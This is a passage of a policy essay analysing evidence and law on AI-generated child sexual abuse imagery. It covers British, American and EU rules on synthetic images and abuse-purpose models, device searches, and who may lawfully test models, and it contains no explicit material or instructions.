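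Ó Ciardha and colleagues call the claim that AI CSAM is "harmless or less harmful" extraordinary, and say it needs extraordinary evidence. That standard is reasonable for "harmless", but much less so for "less harmful" when the image is wholly synthetic, because a recording of abuse can only be made if somebody abuses a child. Synthetic images might still do more harm overall if they were far more numerous or had a worse effect on viewers, but that also needs evidence.

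The burden of proof should depend on the decision being made. A clinic that wanted to give patients synthetic material should have to show that it reduces offending. A government that wants to punish people for possessing it should also have to justify doing so. Caution alone doesn't settle whether to ban synthetic images, because if they did stop some people from abusing children, a ban would also put children at risk.

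The summary of the IWF's *Harm without limits* says that AI CSAM "increases the risk of contact offending". The evidence supports the more cautious wording that the IWF's Smith used in Ofcom's announcement, that such material "may increase" the risk.

### Police time

The argument about police time avoids this problem. Officers may waste time on a child who does not exist or, worse, dismiss a real child as synthetic.

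This argument applies best to realistic images that don't depict a real child. If an image shows a known victim, the police may already know who she is. If it was made from an ordinary photograph of a child, time spent looking for that child isn't wasted, because the child is real and NCMEC's cases suggest that the offender may be someone close to them.

Pfefferkorn (2024) predicted in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that platforms would report all AI CSAM and overload the American reporting system. Her Stanford colleague Shelby Grossman said that realistic AI content would almost certainly flood the tipline in the coming years, according to a 2024 news summary from NCJA, an American criminal-justice association.

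NCMEC received 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI division and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Of the remaining 400,000 or so, companies described just over 7,000 as involving users who generated or possessed AI CSAM. More than 145,000 involved using AI on an existing CSAM file, which in many cases probably showed a real child. Another 133,000 did not explain how AI was involved, so it is unknown how many involved synthetic children.

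Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, published in 2025, found that mainstream platforms did not systematically try to tell NCMEC whether the material they reported was AI-generated, which left NCMEC and the police to work it out. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that platforms have a good reason to hesitate, because wrongly labelling an image as AI-generated could delay help for a child in danger.

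Frontline platform staff told the Stanford researchers that they thought AI CSAM was still uncommon on their services. This fits the IWF's figures, which put AI at under 2% of criminal files in 2025. A small share can still cause trouble if each doubtful image takes hours to check, but the IWF, NCMEC and Britain's National Crime Agency have not published how long these checks take. Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* quotes the agency's deputy director, Helen Rance, as saying that AI CSAM "fuels and escalates offending". She also said that police were arresting nearly 1,000 people and safeguarding over 1,200 children a month, but those totals cover all online child sexual abuse.

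The clearest police example is Operation Cumberland, in which Europol supported authorities from 19 countries in February 2025 against a group that distributed fully AI-generated CSAM. They identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material made the case exceptionally challenging for investigators.

The IWF cites the operation as evidence that AI CSAM harms police work. But the difficulty Europol described was legal, and investigators knew the material was synthetic. There were no reports that they had spent months looking for children who did not exist. The operation also shows that enforcing a ban on synthetic images takes police time, which could be well spent if the suspects were also a danger to real children.

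As AI images become harder to recognise, the risk of missing a real child will probably grow, along with the risk that a defendant dismisses a genuine recording as fake. However, the IWF says that such defences are still limited in child sexual abuse cases.

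## Should wholly synthetic images and the models that make them be crimes?

There is a good case for outlawing AI models built to produce CSAM, and a weaker one for punishing people who keep wholly synthetic images to themselves. Britain already bans realistic synthetic images and has passed a law against the models. American courts protect some private possession of such images. The EU has provisionally agreed to criminalise both the images and making the tools, possibly with an exception for private use.

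Most objections to these laws are not aimed at the IWF in particular.

### Britain's offence against models

Britain's existing ban on realistic AI images of child abuse did not cover the models designed to produce them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the image-generator offence to cover those models.

A person commits the offence by making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating CSAM, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. The "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence should cover selling access to a model as well as selling a copy. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

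Someone charged with possession has a defence if they can prove that they were sent the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possession or supply also has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the model was. Other defences cover the investigation and prevention of crime, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, which regulates online safety. An internet company that unknowingly hosts an illegal model for a user commits no offence if it removes the model promptly after finding out.

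In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the offence also covers models built to produce prohibited images, such as obscene cartoons. Possessing such a cartoon carries a maximum sentence of three years, so someone could face a longer sentence for the model than for the cartoon. Scotland's version of the offence excludes drawings.

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* collection page, but in late August the official text still listed the offence as awaiting a start date.

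The government argues in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that offenders are optimising ordinary AI models to produce abuse imagery and selling them to each other. It cites a web page the IWF found, which linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. A ban on models like those is easy to justify, because their purpose is to make new abuse images of a particular person, and the police should not have to wait until somebody uses one.

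### The American courts

In the United States, the law on possession depends on whether the image shows a real child, whether it is obscene and where the person keeps it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films at home. In 1990 it allowed Ohio to ban possession of abuse images of real children, even at home, because Ohio was protecting the victims rather than trying to control the owner's mind.

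Congress extended the federal ban in 1996 to computer-generated images that appeared to show a child. The Supreme Court struck that extension down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), after rejecting four arguments that are still in use today:

- The government argued that abusers could use virtual images to groom children. The Court replied that the government could not ban material for adults just because children might see it.
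- The government argued that the images would whet the appetites of potential abusers. The Court found that it had shown only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse.
- The government argued that a ban would help to eliminate the market for real abuse images. The Court found this implausible, because few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if computer images sold just as well.
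- The government argued that virtual images made it harder to prosecute people for real ones. The Court replied that the government could not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

The Court's 2002 argument that convincing synthetic images would drive real ones off the market looks weaker now, because such images exist and people still make and share recordings of real abuse. Its rejection of the claim that synthetic images encourage abuse has held up better, since researchers still haven't shown that viewing them causes people to abuse children.

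The ruling did not affect the separate ban on altering pictures of real, identifiable children, which nobody had challenged in that case.

In 2003 Congress passed a law that covers images of children who do not exist, but only if the images are obscene. Under American law, material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

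Prosecutors used that law against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer charged in Wisconsin. They allege that he made realistic images with a general-purpose image generator and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They concede that none of the charged images shows a real child. In 2025 a district judge dismissed the possession charge but kept the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor.

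The government appealed and lost on 25 August 2026. In its ruling, *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026), the Seventh Circuit rejected the argument that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults. It also found that the government had repeated the claims about harm that failed in 2002, without better evidence. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and called the results inconclusive.

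This protection is binding only on federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it covers only what a person keeps at home. Anyone who generates an image at home has also produced it, so prosecutors can often charge production instead. The Independent reported that Anderegg had claimed a right to produce obscene material at home as well as possess it. The appeals court did not decide whether there is a right to produce it, which matters more to users of image generators than the right to possess it.

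Two of the three appeal judges said they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court. Writing for both, Judge Lee suggested that AI might create demand for real abuse images as training data, which would link synthetic images to real victims in a way the 2002 Court had no reason to consider. He also cited the New York Times article whose headline about a flood of AI images relied on Amazon's misleading reports, but only to show how realistic the images had become.

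### The EU's disputed exemption

Some EU countries have had no clear law on possessing AI CSAM or designing tools to make it. A revised directive would require every member state to meet a minimum standard.

National governments agreed their negotiating position in December 2024. In the Council of the EU's *The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), they stated that accessing abuse material is "often the first step towards hands-on abuse", whether the abuse shown is real or only realistic. The evidence doesn't support such a general claim. The claim also fits badly with the personal-use exemption the governments wanted. If viewing these images were a first step towards abuse, there would be little reason to excuse people who did it in private.

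The exemption predates the AI debate. The EU's 2011 directive lets member states exempt realistic images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use. The exemption applies only if the person used no abuse images of real children to make them and there is no risk that they will spread.

In July 2025 the IWF called the proposed exemption a "deeply concerning loophole" (IWF, 2025). Its interim chief executive, Derek Ray-Hill, said there could be no justifiable exception, because offenders make new images of known victims and have trained AI models on existing abuse images. These are strong reasons to ban those images, but an exemption on the 2011 terms wouldn't apply to them. His reasons for a ban don't cover an image made without any of that material.

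The IWF wanted governments to accept the European Parliament's position instead. Parliament had voted 599 to 2, with 62 abstentions, for the amendments summarised in its *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*. The amendments covered realistic images however they were made, and set a maximum sentence of at least two years for possessing CSAM for private use.

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 22 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Parliament's lead negotiator, Jeroen Lenaers, wrote that AI-generated abuse material would be illegal across the EU. The IWF (2026) welcomed the deal and said it would criminalise possession. Neither said whether the deal kept the personal-use exemption, and a general ban on possession can still contain exceptions. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-safety groups, was still waiting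 for the final text.

The deal still has to be formally adopted before it becomes law. A legislative tracker, BILL's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, recorded a parliamentary committee's approval on 4 November. The IWF has won most of what it asked for, but the final wording will determine whether it got the ban "with no exceptions" that it demanded in March.

### Punishing private possession

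Some opponents of criminalization argue that the state should not punish a person for privately generating an image that depicts no real child. They cite *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the US Supreme Court protected the private possession of obscene material at home. The Court later declined to extend that protection to child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), though that case concerned images of real children. Supporters of criminalization reply that synthetic images can still harm children, because models may be trained on images of real abuse, offenders can use the output to groom victims, and realistic fakes make it harder for investigators to identify children who need help.

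An image is not quite the same as a thought, because its owner can copy it, lose control of it or show it to a child. Anderegg allegedly sent images to a child, but sending them is a separate crime, which prosecutors can still try him for without the possession charge.

The best reply from supporters of a ban is that legal synthetic images could make it harder to prosecute people for possessing real ones. The IWF says AI videos can now be indistinguishable from genuine recordings. If private synthetic images were legal, someone caught with recordings of real abuse could claim they were all fake, and prosecutors might struggle to prove otherwise. Justice Clarence Thomas anticipated this in 2002, when he wrote that the government might be justified in restricting some lawful images if technology made the laws against real ones impossible to enforce.

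This argument is serious but still mostly a forecast, since the IWF itself says that such defences are limited so far. A government could also address the problem without a complete ban by requiring defendants to prove that an image is synthetic. Britain already places the burden of proof on defendants in several of its image-generator defences. Someone who made an image might have records of how they did it, but someone who downloaded it from a stranger probably couldn't prove it was synthetic. Such a rule would also risk convicting innocent people, but it would affect fewer of them than a complete ban.

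The argument about realism also can't justify banning drawings, because nobody would mistake a cartoon for a recording. Yet Britain's 2009 law covers some drawings, and American law can too. In Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a federal appeal court rejected a challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, because the Constitution does not protect obscenity, even when the children shown are fictional. The jury had also convicted Seaton of possessing child pornography under a different law. Hall and Carpenter's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the case, which they said concerned a hand-drawn cartoon of no real or real-looking person. A ban on such pictures would have to be justified by their effect on viewers, for which the evidence is weak, or by morality.

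Critics also worry that broad laws will criminalise serious fiction. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court pointed out that Shakespeare's Juliet is 13 and that films such as *American Beauty* deal with teenage sexuality. The American obscenity test protects work with serious artistic value. Britain's test for realistic images is whether they are indecent, so a film-maker who used AI for a harrowing scene would have less protection in Britain.

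Teenagers are another difficulty. The European Parliament wanted to exempt consensual sexual activity between peers, but that exemption is hard to apply to an image of someone who does not exist and cannot consent. In Britain, a 16-year-old who generates a realistic, indecent picture of an imaginary 16-year-old commits a crime. Prosecutors may sensibly decline to charge him, but he would depend on their discretion. The case is quite different if he makes an image of a classmate, because there is a real victim.

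### Searching private devices

A ban on private possession is hard to enforce without searching people's devices. The British Act gives border officers a new power to make travellers unlock their phones when the officers reasonably suspect that the phones hold CSAM. The power covers all CSAM, and the case for it doesn't depend on AI.

The government says the scan takes about 15 seconds and looks only for images already in the police database, so it would miss a newly generated image. But officers can arrest a traveller who refuses the scan without reasonable cause and seize the phone for a full forensic examination, which could find new images and much else.

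In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent. The government reports that 70% yielded actionable intelligence, of which 33% was relevant to child protection. It doesn't explain what the rest concerned. The figures suggest that the searches can be useful, but that a search justified by child protection may often turn up something unrelated. The requirement for reasonable suspicion is a real safeguard if officers apply it strictly.

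### When is a model built for abuse?

The government says the image-generator offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the Act contains no general exemption for them. They are protected because the offence covers only models made or adapted for use in creating CSAM. A general image generator isn't covered just because a user can misuse it.

In many cases a model's purpose will be obvious, such as when it was trained on recordings of a known victim and advertised to offenders. It is harder to classify a model that someone has adapted for legal adult pornography, knowing that other people use it to make images of children. The Act also covers things made to facilitate the creation of CSAM, and courts will have to decide how broadly to interpret "facilitate". Prosecutors will often need to infer a model's purpose from its training material, its advertising or its maker's messages.

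This matters most to open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify. They can't withdraw copies already downloaded or control how they are used. If the law made them responsible for every misuse, their only safe choice would be to stop publishing. A test based on purpose avoids that result, but leaves some uncertainty for a developer who keeps distributing a model after learning that offenders favour it. Knowledge of misuse alone shouldn't make a general tool count as one made for abuse.

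The EU negotiators chose a similar approach. Lenaers (2026), in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online*, wrote that the directive "targets intent and design" and does not criminalise general-purpose or open AI. The IWF's summary of the deal lists designing, adapting, distributing and supplying systems made specifically to generate abuse imagery, but not possessing them, so Britain's offence appears to go further.

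A purpose test will miss a general model that easily produces abuse images because its developer took no precautions. Criminal law is poorly suited to that problem, and product regulation would work better. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved a ban on "nudifier" apps in June 2026, as part of changes to the EU's AI rules. The IWF's demand for safety testing before release is also a form of product regulation.

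### Who may test the models?

A developer who tests whether a model can produce CSAM risks breaking the law, because a successful test creates an illegal image. British ministers therefore planned to let designated AI companies and child-safety organisations run such tests, according to Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability*. The new Act also lets the Secretary of State permit chosen organisations to possess image generators for purposes such as testing.

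This is a sensible reform, but it helps only those the government chooses. An academic or small open-weight developer without permission might argue that their tests were meant to prevent crime, but they would have to prove it after being charged, which is a strong reason not to run the tests. The government could reduce this by publishing clear criteria and letting independent researchers apply.

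The IWF is an obvious candidate to do the testing. Its analysts know the law, have experience assessing illegal images and already work under an agreement with the police and prosecutors. The IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) said that the EU's AI Act should help companies work with "designated authorities like the IWF" to test their models. The statement also called for a complete ban on AI CSAM and the tools used to create it.

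These roles conflict. The IWF campaigns for tougher rules, which gives it an interest in finding that models fail, but it also has AI developers among its paying members, which gives it an interest in finding that their models pass. These interests may not cancel out, because the IWF could be strict with the industry in general and lenient with its members. There is no evidence that it has been either, but outsiders would struggle to check because they couldn't lawfully repeat the tests.

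Legislators already rely heavily on the IWF. Lenaers said a visit to the charity reinforced his belief that a new law was needed, and the British government used its figures to justify the image-generator offence. The government's factsheet also repeats the apparent mix-up of images and videos in the IWF's severity statistics.

The conflict of interest doesn't disqualify the IWF, especially when so few organisations can do this work. But it shouldn't be the only tester or the sole judge of a member's model. The government could require every tester to publish its methods and pass rates, and have a second designated body repeat a sample of the tests.
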